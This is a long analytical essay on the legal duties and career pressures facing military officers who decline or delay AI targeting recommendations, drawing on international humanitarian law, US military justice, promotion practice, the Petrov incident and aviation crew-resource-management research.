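Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks this duty is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. That matters for the United States and Israel, two of the main users of AI targeting, because neither has joined. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025, but the United States had only signed it and Israel had done neither.

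A further paragraph of Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty to cancel as customary law too. An officer whose AI system recommends such an attack therefore has a legal duty to refuse, or at least delay. The article's wording does not limit this duty to planners, so it also applies to a pilot or drone crew who can still call off the attack.

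This duty applies when the problem "becomes apparent", and a vague unease about the software probably doesn't meet that standard. An officer who only has doubts can rely instead on the duty to verify, which supports delaying action on the recommendation while somebody checks it. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* adds that forces cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. If the system produced its estimate at nine and families arrived at eleven, the commander needs a new estimate.

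How long an officer may or must wait depends on what is feasible. The ICRC's list of relevant factors includes the protection of the attacker's own forces, the available alternatives and the need to save certain weapons for later. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire therefore has less time to check than one whose target is an empty warehouse. But Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems to be the right reading of the duty, since otherwise a headquarters could escape it by setting a faster schedule. The argument helps the individual officer less, because someone else usually sets the schedule.

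American policy gives commanders a good deal of discretion. The Pentagon revised its law of war manual in 2023, and the Lieber Institute's *What's In a Presumption?* quotes the new rule that decision-makers must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* explains that the manual also allows an attack despite "some doubt" if the commander decides in good faith and takes feasible precautions. When the Pentagon announced the revision, it said that the law did not prevent commanders from acting at the "speed of relevance". An American officer with moderate doubts about a target may therefore often attack lawfully, but may also lawfully wait. When the law of armed conflict permits both, other pressures can determine the officer's choice.

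### Four cases

One of those pressures is military discipline. American service members are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a criminal code that covers offences such as disobedience and dereliction (failing to perform a duty one knew or should have known about). The table assumes that the commander has authority to approve the strike and that no superior has ordered it.

| System's advice | Commander's decision | Exposure under the law of armed conflict | Exposure under US military discipline |
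|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Strikes | Real, if a reasonably well-informed commander would have seen that the attack was unlawful. A criminal conviction needs at least recklessness. | Dereliction, if the commander skipped required checks |
| Strike | Declines or delays | Almost none. Declining is compulsory if the attack appears unlawful. | Usually little, but serious if the commander had a specific duty to engage |
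| Hold fire | Holds fire | Almost none | As in the row above, with the warning as evidence of a good reason |
| Hold fire | Strikes | Highest, because the warning was part of the available information and may help to prove recklessness | Dereliction or breach of the rules of engagement, if the commander had no good reason to override |

Warnings like the one in the last row are not always binding. A commander who watched the family leave the building after the system counted them would have better information than the system. But that commander should record what the drone feed showed, because an investigator will start from the warning.

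The law of armed conflict rarely punishes an officer for not attacking, though some people argue that military discipline may. No rule of the law of armed conflict obliges a commander to attack a lawful target, and the Hostages judges said that an army must obey the law even if it loses a battle or a war as a result. Commanders can commit crimes by inaction, as List did, but his crime was failing to stop his own side's killings. An officer who rejects the recommended plan and attacks in another way can still be liable. For example, if the system proposed a small bomb and the commander chose a large one without good reason, the commander may have broken the duty to minimise civilian harm.

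Whether declining AI advice is an offence depends on what the officer's duty was. Article 99 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes misbehaviour before the enemy, with a maximum penalty of death. This includes wilfully failing to do one's utmost to engage enemy forces that one has a duty to engage. But the Manual for Courts-Martial, the official guide to trying cases under the code, gives the example of someone who refuses a lawful order to go on a combat patrol, which is very different from a commander who postpones a strike to get another drone pass. A commander with authority to decide on targets performs that duty by making a decision, including a decision not to strike.

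Defending one's own unit is different, because officers can be punished for failing to do it. After the Iraqi attack on the USS Stark in 1987, the US Navy reprimanded the captain and his tactical action officer for failing to defend the ship, and both left the service. Nobody was disciplined over the Vincennes the following year. An officer comparing the two cases could easily conclude that the Navy is more likely to punish a failure to fire than a mistaken shot. But these are only two cases, and the Stark's officers had left their ship unready to defend itself, which is a more basic failure than declining to fire on a doubtful target.

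Military disciplinary law can also punish careless approval. Dereliction covers negligence, which Galić excluded, so an officer who approved a wrong target without making the required checks could commit an offence under national law without committing a war crime. When dereliction causes death, the American maximum rises to 18 months' confinement if the dereliction was negligent and two years if it was wilful.

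American forces have rarely used that power against people who struck the wrong target. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building. US Central Command's investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. A tribunal applying Galić would also have considered recklessness. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. The Pentagon punished no one after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021.

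American forces bombed a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, killing at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. Four and a half months later, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) noted that the Defense Department had still issued no official statement. Outsiders cannot apply the reasonable commander standard until they know what information the planners had and how they used it.

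The two bodies of law diverge when the system advises a strike and the officer declines, but mostly where the officer has a specific duty to engage. Weak enforcement probably matters more than this divergence. An officer who approves a mistaken strike in good faith faces little legal risk under either body of law, which removes much of the legal incentive to go to the trouble of refusing.

### Whether the machine's output becomes the measure

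AI could change the legal standard without anyone rewriting a treaty. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) notes that the law of targeting uses open terms such as "doubt" and "excessive", and leaves commanders a wide margin in applying them. Software that sorts fighters from civilians needs a numerical threshold, so someone has to decide how probable it must be that a person is a fighter.

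Vestner calls the result "objectivisation". He expects preset levels of statistical certainty to replace the judgment of a reasonable commander acting in good faith as the legal standard. He finds it more plausible that commanders who work with the numbers every day will start to reason in the same way than that lawyers will confine the new standard to machines. Vestner, who serves as a reserve legal adviser in the Swiss armed forces, presents this mainly as an evolution of the law. It could even help an officer who wants to refuse, because the officer could cite the rule if, for example, the threshold were 90% and the system reported 84%.

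Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht, considers the same trend dangerous. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she warns that a decision may be justified on the algorithm's terms and still break the law. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage requires a judgment about a particular place and moment, and she thinks commanders will lose the habit of making that judgment if software presents the question as a calculation.

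Her main precedent is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which American forces used in the campaigns that followed the attacks of September 2001. It set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher level, but it did not define what was lawful. Critics argue that it still worked as an anchor, because once a headquarters has a limit of ten, an estimate of eight looks acceptable before anyone has asked what the strike would achieve. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018.

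A confidence threshold could have a similar effect. A force might approve every target scoring at least 90% and, over some weeks, strike 1,000 targets with an average score of 94%. If the scores are accurate, about 60 of those targets would be wrong. Each commander could say that 94% was a reasonable basis for the strike, even though the force would know in advance to expect about 60 errors. The test under Article 57 is whether anyone could feasibly have checked further, and a score above the threshold does not settle that. But an officer who delayed a target at 94% might have to explain why they had treated it differently from the others.

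Other lawyers doubt that the standard needs to change. Neither the Hostages judgment nor Galić depends on where a commander's information came from. A machine's score is one more piece of evidence, and a reasonable commander gives it as much weight as the machine's record and the other evidence justify. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes Israeli procedure in a similar way, saying that the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase of work on a target, before the intelligence and legal reviews.

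Schmitt and Schauss (2019) also offer an argument against any fixed number, whoever sets it. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, they reject the common habit of treating certainty as a threshold that a target either meets or misses, because forces don't actually choose targets that way. How much certainty is enough also depends on the circumstances of the attack. A score of 94% might be ample for a rocket launcher about to fire from an open field, but too low for an apartment block that could still be attacked the next day.

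The text of the law better supports the second group. Nothing in Article 57 or the judgments gives a machine's output special authority, and no court appears to have judged a commander for following or rejecting AI advice. But the first group is worried about practice, which could change well before a court hears such a case. Most decisions go to a staff lawyer or an investigating officer and never reach a judge. That reviewer may see the machine's number in a log and find it natural to ask why the commander departed from it. The rule against hindsight would stop the reviewer from considering that the machine proved right, but not from considering that it had made the recommendation.

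Better technology can also make the standard stricter, because the law may expect a force to take the additional precautions that technology makes feasible, as Shoker and Dorsey point out in *Testing the Limits*. They cite a Pentagon report that, in an Army exercise, an AI assistant and a tool made for Maven to map the civilian environment cut the time needed to validate information about that environment by 97%. At that rate a one-hour check would take less than two minutes, and a commander with access to both tools could hardly argue that there had been no time to check. Shoker and Dorsey caution that saving time does not show that the checks were any good.

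The legal argument for a delay may be getting stronger, but they also describe cuts to the staff who would help an officer make it. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers. Meanwhile, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

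### Information that the system selected

Under the standard, commanders are judged on the information available to them, but the AI system may have filtered out some information before it reached them. Talbert calls this problem the triage trap.

"Available" information could mean only what the system displayed, in which case a commander who used that sensibly is legally safe. The Hostages judges' treatment of List points to a wider reading, which includes what a commander could have obtained by asking. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable targeting decision needs a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment, along with its uncertainties and the other possible explanations. A bare score of 0.94 contains almost none of this, so on this view a commander who has only the score, and has time to ask for the rest, would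 act unreasonably by approving.

But even a diligent commander cannot reconstruct how the system was built. Wolf breaks the process into stages. People first decide which classes of people are lawful targets, how to sort individuals into those classes, and which features the system will use. The system then classifies each person, and later it or another tool identifies and locates them. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including those far from the operator who gives final approval.

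Wolf uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that they are true. If they are accurate, the officer's final check could do little. Confirming that a target is male does not correct for a badly chosen feature. If someone had lowered the threshold that morning to produce more names, the officer might not know that the list had become less reliable.

Dorsey and Bo add that lawyers and governments have paid less attention to decision support than to autonomous weapons because they assume it only assists a human. A careful review at the end of the decision process cannot replace precautions that nobody took earlier.

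Some errors will also look right to the commander. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl describes software that screens people for threats by how they walk. The system may flag a civilian with a disability as a danger because the training data did not include the way they move. A commander who also assumes that such movement is suspicious will see nothing odd in the recommendation. Greipl thinks the law assumes an ideal decision-maker who is free of bias and in control of the tools, and that no real headquarters has such a person.

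A commander can therefore reasonably rely on information the system selected, but only if the commander knows how the system has performed in similar settings, sees at least some of the evidence behind the recommendation, and has a source of information that the system did not filter. If those conditions are not met and there is time to wait, the commander has good legal grounds to wait. If the commander could not have known that they were not met, the failure lies with the people who designed, tested or fielded the system. The state may then have broken the law even though no individual has committed a crime.

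### When advice becomes an order

Rejecting a software recommendation is not disobedience, because software has no rank. That changes when a superior adopts the recommendation and directs a subordinate to carry it out. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an order can take any form and be sent by any means as long as the subordinate can understand it. A tasking that arrives through the targeting software is therefore an order if a commander issued it, even if the software wrote every word. General encouragement to trust the system, however, is not an order to strike a particular building.

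Standing instructions are harder to classify. A commander might order crews to engage anything the system scores as hostile above a certain threshold, unless they have contrary evidence. The system's output would then trigger an order that a human had given in advance. A crew member who ignored the output would be disobeying the commander, and the threshold that Vestner expects to shape commanders' judgment would bind their subordinates directly.

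Wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer can bring up to five years' confinement under Article 90 of the code, or death in time of war. Article 92 covers other failures to obey and dereliction of duty. Under the Manual, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own peril. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

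Obeying an order is legally much safer than refusing it. A subordinate who carries out an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. If the order was doubtful but not plainly illegal, an officer who obeyed will probably be protected. An officer who refused depends on a military judge later finding the order unlawful, since an honest belief that it was unlawful is generally not enough. The law therefore favours obedience in the doubtful cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

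An order based on a bad recommendation will seldom look illegal. Suppose a colonel orders a strike on a building that the system has identified as a command post. The order is lawful on its face, and the colonel may believe the identification. A drone operator then sees people carrying stretchers through the front door. The operator now has information that the colonel lacks, and it triggers the duty to suspend an attack that appears unlawful. Another operator who distrusts the software but has seen nothing unusual has no such ground for refusing, and a refusal would probably count as disobedience.

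An officer who quietly waits for more information may already be disobeying, because the Manual requires immediate compliance unless the order indicates otherwise. It is safer to report the new fact at once and ask the superior to confirm, change or postpone the order. If the superior agrees to wait, they share responsibility for the delay. If the superior confirms the strike after hearing about the stretchers, they can no longer claim not to have known, and the operator can more easily show that the order was plainly unlawful.

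### The American dispute over unlawful orders

The law on refusing orders became the subject of a political dispute in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video reminding service members that they can refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who is still subject to military law. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay.

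In February, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge, Richard Leon, temporarily blocked Kelly's punishment on free-speech grounds. The government appealed Leon's ruling, and the case, which concerns what a retired officer may say in public, was still unresolved at the end of the month. Neither decision changed the rules on when a serving officer may refuse an order, and the statement in the video summarized those rules correctly.

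The argument over the right to refuse illegal orders intensified in late November 2025, after reports that American forces had struck a suspected drug-smuggling boat a second time that September and killed survivors of the first strike. The administration defended the attack as lawful. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order, because anyone who receives it can see what is wrong with it. An officer told to strike a building that an AI system has labelled a command post cannot tell from the order alone whether it is illegal. The right to refuse would help that officer only after someone had found out what the building was.

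## What declining a sanctioned tool can do to a career

An officer can lose a career without breaking any law. Superiors assess officers regularly, promotion boards compare the assessments, and officers who fall behind usually have to leave. No public data connect officers' overrides of AI recommendations to their later promotions, so the argument that refusing harms a career depends mostly on how the personnel system works and what its leaders reward. Some support comes from civilian jobs in which voters or managers could punish people for ignoring an algorithm.

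### How officers rise

The American military services assess about 215,000 active-duty commissioned officers, according to *Military Officer Performance* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In the Army, an officer's immediate superior writes a report, and a more senior officer, the senior rater, compares the officer with others of the same rank. The senior rater must limit the top category to fewer than half of them. A board later reads the files and picks whom to promote, though its members may never have met the candidates.

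Promotion gets harder with rank. Under a long-standing guideline, about 80% of eligible captains become majors, 70% of majors become lieutenant colonels, and 50% of lieutenant colonels become colonels. At those rates, only 28% of captains would get all three promotions. Captains and majors who are passed over twice usually have to leave the service.

Most files are good, so one bad entry can outweigh years of good work. Suppose 100 officers compete for 50 places and 60 of them have no bad entries. The board could fill every place without considering the other 40, whatever they had achieved. A reprimand can put an officer among the 40. Relief from command, in which a superior removes a commander before the tour ends, is usually worse because it produces an adverse report and cuts short the command experience that boards look for.

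Rejecting one recommendation would rarely lead to formal action, but it could lower the officer's ranking. A senior rater who has assessed ten majors can put at most four in the top category. If a major who delayed two strikes slips from fourth to fifth, he or she loses the top rating, even without any written criticism.

The major might never learn why. When GAO did its review, the Army and the Marine Corps did not require superiors to give officers feedback after each report. Army officials told GAO in February 2026 that changing the regulation could take three to five years.

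### Zero-defect culture

A zero-defect culture is a personnel climate in which one recorded mistake can end an officer's advancement. It gives officers a reason to do whatever is least likely to leave a mistake on file. That does not always mean obeying the machine, though officers may expect an approved tool to give them the kind of cover that Hay described.

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) showed how the demand for perfect records eroded honesty in the US Army. Wong and Gerras, who both taught at the Army War College, based the study on discussions with officers. Wong had calculated in 2002 that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. This was impossible, but officers still had to certify that their units had complied, and many did. According to the study, the Army speaks of honour but "practices zero defects, pencil-whipping, and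 checking the box" (reprinted in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* on the naval affairs website CIMSEC).

*Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the study, warned that the only officer to report less than 100% compliance might destroy their own career. Senior officers knew that perfect results were impossible but still expected them.

The study is more than a decade old, concerns routine administration, and does not measure how many officers lied. But it gives reason to doubt any safeguard that relies on a signature. If a headquarters required every approver to certify that they had checked the evidence behind a target, but set a pace that made checking impossible, many would probably sign anyway, and the file would show a careful review that never took place.

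### Hegseth's two messages

On 30 September 2025, Hegseth told an audience of generals and admirals that he would end the "zero-defect command culture". Risk-averse officers "execute not to lose, instead of to win", he said, according to Olay (2025), in *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*. He also called the desire for a blemish-free record "the worst of all incentives", as quoted in the Department of War's *Hegseth Says Promotions, Retention to be Based on Meritocracy, Not Quotas* (2025). (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

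He backed the speech with directives, which appear in a set of memos that opens with the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025). He gave officials 45 days to rewrite the policy on adverse information, meaning the damaging findings that promotion boards see. Under the new policy:

- An allegation would count only if the evidence made it more likely than not.
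- Boards would generally disregard material more than ten years old.
- Boards could not hold the same matter against an officer at one promotion after another, unless the law required it.

A separate memo said that an open investigation should not normally block a promotion by itself. A lawyer who spoke to Task & Purpose welcomed the changes because the old system held back careers before anyone had found the accused guilty.

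These changes would help an officer whom investigators suspected of a bad override, but not the major who slipped from fourth to fifth, since a lower ranking is not adverse information. They could also make it harder to complain of retaliation. Inspectors now have seven duty days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and they must normally dismiss complaints received more than a year after the event. An officer who first suspects retaliation when a promotion board passes them over may already have missed that deadline.

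Hegseth was less forgiving about AI. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means that a system does what people intend, and in an office can mean that departments agree with one another. On either reading, he was telling people with doubts that delay was the greater risk.

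He also told the department to manage adoption rates as a "decisive" variable and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission-impact figures. Officials would review the funding of exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. He called these expectations "AI fitness standards". Under his 2025 memo on physical fitness, someone who fails the standard can lose a promotion. The AI strategy has no such penalty, but officers could easily notice the parallel.

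Three days later, Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He cited administrative barriers, such as slow contracting and restrictions on data sharing, but also testing and evaluation. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that he expected every leader to champion the effort.

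### Risk-taker or obstacle

Taken literally, Hegseth's speech protects an officer who refuses. He complained that commanders avoid tough choices "for fear of rocking the boat". An officer who holds up a strike that everyone else wants is making such a choice, accepting a personal risk for the sake of a better decision.

Hegseth asked for "risk takers and aggressive leaders", and superiors may see an officer who holds fire as timid even when the choice took courage. An officer who strikes despite the system's warning about civilians looks much more like the leader he described. If superiors apply the new tolerance for mistakes in that spirit, they will forgive a reckless override more readily than a cautious one.

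The department has rewarded defiance in at least one case. Stuart Scheller, a Marine lieutenant colonel, faced a court martial after publicly criticising the withdrawal from Afghanistan. He now advises the Pentagon on personnel and chairs a committee that is designing a new test for future generals, Task & Purpose reported. But unlike Scheller, who defied an earlier leadership, an officer who resists AI would be defying the current one.

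Colonels also have reason to pay attention to what Hegseth wants. NPR's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (March 2026) confirmed that he had personally stopped four Army officers from becoming one-star generals. NPR reported no connection with AI, but the episode showed that a board's approval does not guarantee promotion.

### One target or the whole tool

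How superiors see an officer probably depends most on what the officer declined. An officer who opens the system every day, rejects one target and explains why is using the tool as its defenders say officers should. In a count of users, that officer looks the same as one who approves everything. An officer who won't use the system at all lowers the adoption rate and has to justify doing the work more slowly by hand.

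Opting out is still common with general-purpose AI. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots, the US Department of Defense reported that Hegseth wanted everybody to start using it. DefenseScoop found that people were unsure whether use was compulsory, and that one senior enlisted leader had decided not to use it for the time being. By July 2026 the platform had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The department has about three million personnel, so roughly 1.3 million had not used it, and abstaining was too common to make anyone stand out. An officer who abstains would be more noticeable in a targeting cell, where everyone may have to work from the same list.

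Delay may look worse in the figures than rejection. The strategy calls for measuring "operational cycle-time" on its main projects, and one of those projects, Agent Network, covers AI for decisions from campaign planning to the strike. An officer who waits forty minutes for another drone pass raises the average cycle time, while one who rejects the target in ten seconds barely affects it.

These figures measure projects rather than individual officers. GAO found that the Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps did not require raters to tie an officer's individual goals to those of the organisation, so no one's evaluation need mention a poor adoption rate. Officers could still come under pressure informally, because a general who has to explain slow adoption every month will probably ask which section is slow.

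### When a job depends on agreeing

Judges in some American courts must win competitive partisan elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who also studied bail judges' overrides, found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

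The timing suggests that the judges were protecting their jobs. But the advice was to detain, which is also the choice least likely to embarrass a judge during a campaign, so the finding does not show that people with a career at stake will follow any recommendation. Officers would probably comply more when the system recommends what their superiors already want. That means a strike in a headquarters short of targets, but it could mean holding fire after a notorious attack on civilians. A force could look for a similar pattern by checking whether officers reject fewer recommendations in the months before their evaluations.

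In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, wanted its case managers to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted, down from an earlier target of 3%. STAT relied on internal documents and former employees, one of whom said the company had fired her partly for missing the target. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage, which does not contradict the reported target.

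One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a case manager who gave one patient an extra day would miss the target for that patient. If the company averaged over many patients, the case manager could make up the day only by shortening someone else's stay. Staff were still formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm, but they had almost no room to do so in practice.

The Pentagon's strategy contains no such target. It calls for measuring how much people use AI, which a force can do without tracking how often they agree with it. But the strategy does not define "mission impact." If officials measured it by counting the recommendations that commanders accepted, every refusal would lower the score, and officers could end up in much the same position as the case managers.

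### Stanislav Petrov

Officers who are right to reject a system's output are not always rewarded either. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a false alarm.

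Petrov expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could detect missiles only later in their flight, so at first that proved little. Petrov later said he had never been certain and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

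By Petrov's account, his commander first praised him and promised a reward. Investigators then asked why he had not filled in the log during the alarm, and he answered that he had had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He got a reprimand for the log and no reward. Petrov believed that honouring him would have meant blaming the influential people who had built the system. He moved to a less sensitive post, left the army in 1984 and then went to work for the institute that had developed the system. He denied that anyone had forced him out of the army.

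Events soon proved Petrov right, an advantage that an officer who cancels a strike usually lacks. He still got little credit, because his success exposed someone else's failure. An officer who catches a serious error in a targeting system today could embarrass its sponsors in the same way. The reprimand also shows how easily a superior can find a procedural fault in a decision made under pressure. But this is one case from a secretive Soviet force, known largely from Petrov's own account, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

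### Protecting officers who refuse

CSET recommends that units document AI flaws and user mistakes much as the services already report mishaps. Its summary does not mention protection from punishment, and without that, the reports could become a new source of adverse entries. The American services keep their safety investigations separate from disciplinary inquiries and can promise witnesses not to use confidential statements against them. With a similar promise, an officer could admit to rejecting a target that later proved genuine, and others could learn from the mistake.

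The reports would also have to cover refusals that prevented a bad strike, since these are near misses and would otherwise go unrecorded. Anonymity would help less than it does in civil aviation, because a colonel who was in the room knows who held up the strike. A promise about statements also can't stop a senior rater from quietly ranking someone lower.

CSET also proposes giving military units a responsible AI officer, who would collect the reports and pass them to a higher authority. A worried analyst could then go to someone other than the person waiting for the target. The arrangement would be much weaker if the unit's commander wrote the AI officer's evaluation, so someone outside the unit should write it.

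Staffing may be a bigger problem. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The January strategy, by contrast, gave service chiefs and combatant commanders 30 days to appoint an "AI Integration Lead" to help bring more AI into operations.

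A third remedy is to judge officers on how they made the decision, regardless of the outcome. Reviewers would see what the officer knew, what they checked and why they acted, but not whether the target proved real. This would protect an officer whose careful refusal went wrong and expose a hasty approval that happened to go right. The reviewers would have to come from another headquarters, since colleagues would already know the result.

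Reviewers would also have to examine approvals. If they examined only refusals, officers would have one more reason not to refuse. At the pace of the American campaign in Iran, about 340 targets a day, checking a random 5% of approved strikes would mean 17 reviews a day. That is feasible, but officers might start writing reasons to satisfy the reviewers, as Wong and Gerras would predict. Reviewers could catch some of this by comparing the written reasons with the software's record of which evidence the officer had opened.

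An officer's good judgment also has to be recorded in the promotion file. In May 2026 Hegseth made "joint warfighting ability" a factor in promotions, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. Scheller's committee is working on a related test, the Joint Warfighting Evaluation, for colonels and Navy captains who want to become generals and admirals. *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the evaluation in September.

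The test is meant to assess decision-making, so its designers could include an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong and mark candidates down for accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. A colonel who overruled the adviser at the right moments would then have proof of it on file. A major in a targeting cell, two ranks below, would still depend on what the senior rater thought of a decision to delay.

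## How rank and crew habits affect who speaks up

The person who notices that a recommendation is wrong often cannot stop the action and has to convince a superior who can. The difference in rank or standing that makes a junior reluctant to challenge a senior is called an authority gradient. Airlines know a good deal about these gradients because cockpit voice recorders have preserved what crews said in the minutes before crashes.

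### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Gran Canaria's airport forced many flights to divert to Los Rodeos, on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so when Gran Canaria's airport reopened, a KLM Boeing 747 and then a Pan Am 747 had to taxi along the runway. Low cloud hid both from the control tower. The KLM jet turned round at the far end and began its takeoff without clearance while the Pan Am jet was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history, according to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

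NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* names the KLM crew as Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, First Officer Klaas Meurs and Flight Engineer Willem Schreuder. Van Zanten was also the airline's chief flying instructor (Ministerio de Fomento, *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM Los Rodeos*, 1978), and both of his colleagues raised a doubt.

Meurs spoke up first. At the end of the runway he said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." Van Zanten said he knew that and told him to ask for it. The tower then gave the crew the route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. Meurs was still reading the route back when van Zanten started the takeoff. This time Meurs did not object. He ended his message with "we're now at takeoff", and the controller apparently thought the plane was waiting in position.

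The controller told KLM to stand by just as the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway, and the overlapping messages produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit. Seconds later the Pan Am crew said they would report when they were clear. Schreuder heard this and asked, "Is he not clear, then?" Van Zanten had not caught the question, so Schreuder repeated it. "Oh, yes," van Zanten replied emphatically. Nobody objected again, and the planes collided about 12 seconds later.

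The Spanish investigators thought the captain's "great prestige" might have made it hard for his colleagues to imagine he could be so wrong. They could only infer this, since everyone on the KLM plane died. Van Zanten was also under time pressure. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) describes his growing tension as the weather worsened and his crew neared their legal limit on working hours. Under a Dutch law only a few months old, a captain who exceeded that limit risked a fine, prison or the loss of his licence.

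How the two men phrased their doubts probably mattered too. Meurs told the captain to wait because they lacked a clearance, and van Zanten could satisfy him without admitting a mistake. Schreuder asked a question, so a confident "yes" seemed to settle it. If he had said that Pan Am was still on the runway and that they must stop, van Zanten would have had to stop or openly reject the warning. Even that might have come too late, because the plane had been accelerating for about 20 seconds when Schreuder first spoke.

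### What airlines taught their crews

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet crashed at Portland, Oregon. American investigators criticised the captain for not accepting his juniors' input, and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough. NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979, and United began the first comprehensive American training programme in 1981, according to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. The training, now called crew resource management, teaches crews to voice doubts and captains to listen to them. Some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school". The training later spread beyond the cockpit, and American airlines must also train flight attendants and dispatchers, according to the FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004).

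One technique, graded assertion, gives a junior a series of increasingly firm things to say. The junior first asks a question, which is as far as Schreuder got, then states the concern, then proposes a specific action and, if the danger is immediate, tells the captain to stop.

Under the two-challenge rule, a junior who has raised the same concern twice without getting an adequate answer must do more than talk. In a cockpit that can mean taking the controls, and in other workplaces it usually means going over the senior's head. The rule is easiest to apply when a captain does not respond at all. Van Zanten did respond, so Schreuder would have had to decide that an answer from the chief flying instructor was inadequate.

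Captains can make both techniques easier to use by asking for dissent before anything has gone wrong. If captains say before departure that they want to hear about anything that looks odd, a first officer who speaks up later is doing what the captain asked.

### Does the training work?

Helmreich and colleagues argue that accident rates cannot show whether the training works, because accidents are so rare and the courses vary so much. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year and averages one serious accident per five million flights. Over 20 years it would expect four accidents, or two if training halved the risk. Chance could easily produce either number with or without the training.

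There is better evidence that crew training changes behaviour. Observers on ordinary flights, where crews had nothing to gain by performing well, found that training changed what crews did if it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Pilots' attitudes also improved after the first course. But when Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years later, support for the training's basic ideas had slipped, even among those who had taken refreshers. A small group of pilots in every airline rejected the training altogether, and remedial courses did little to change their minds.

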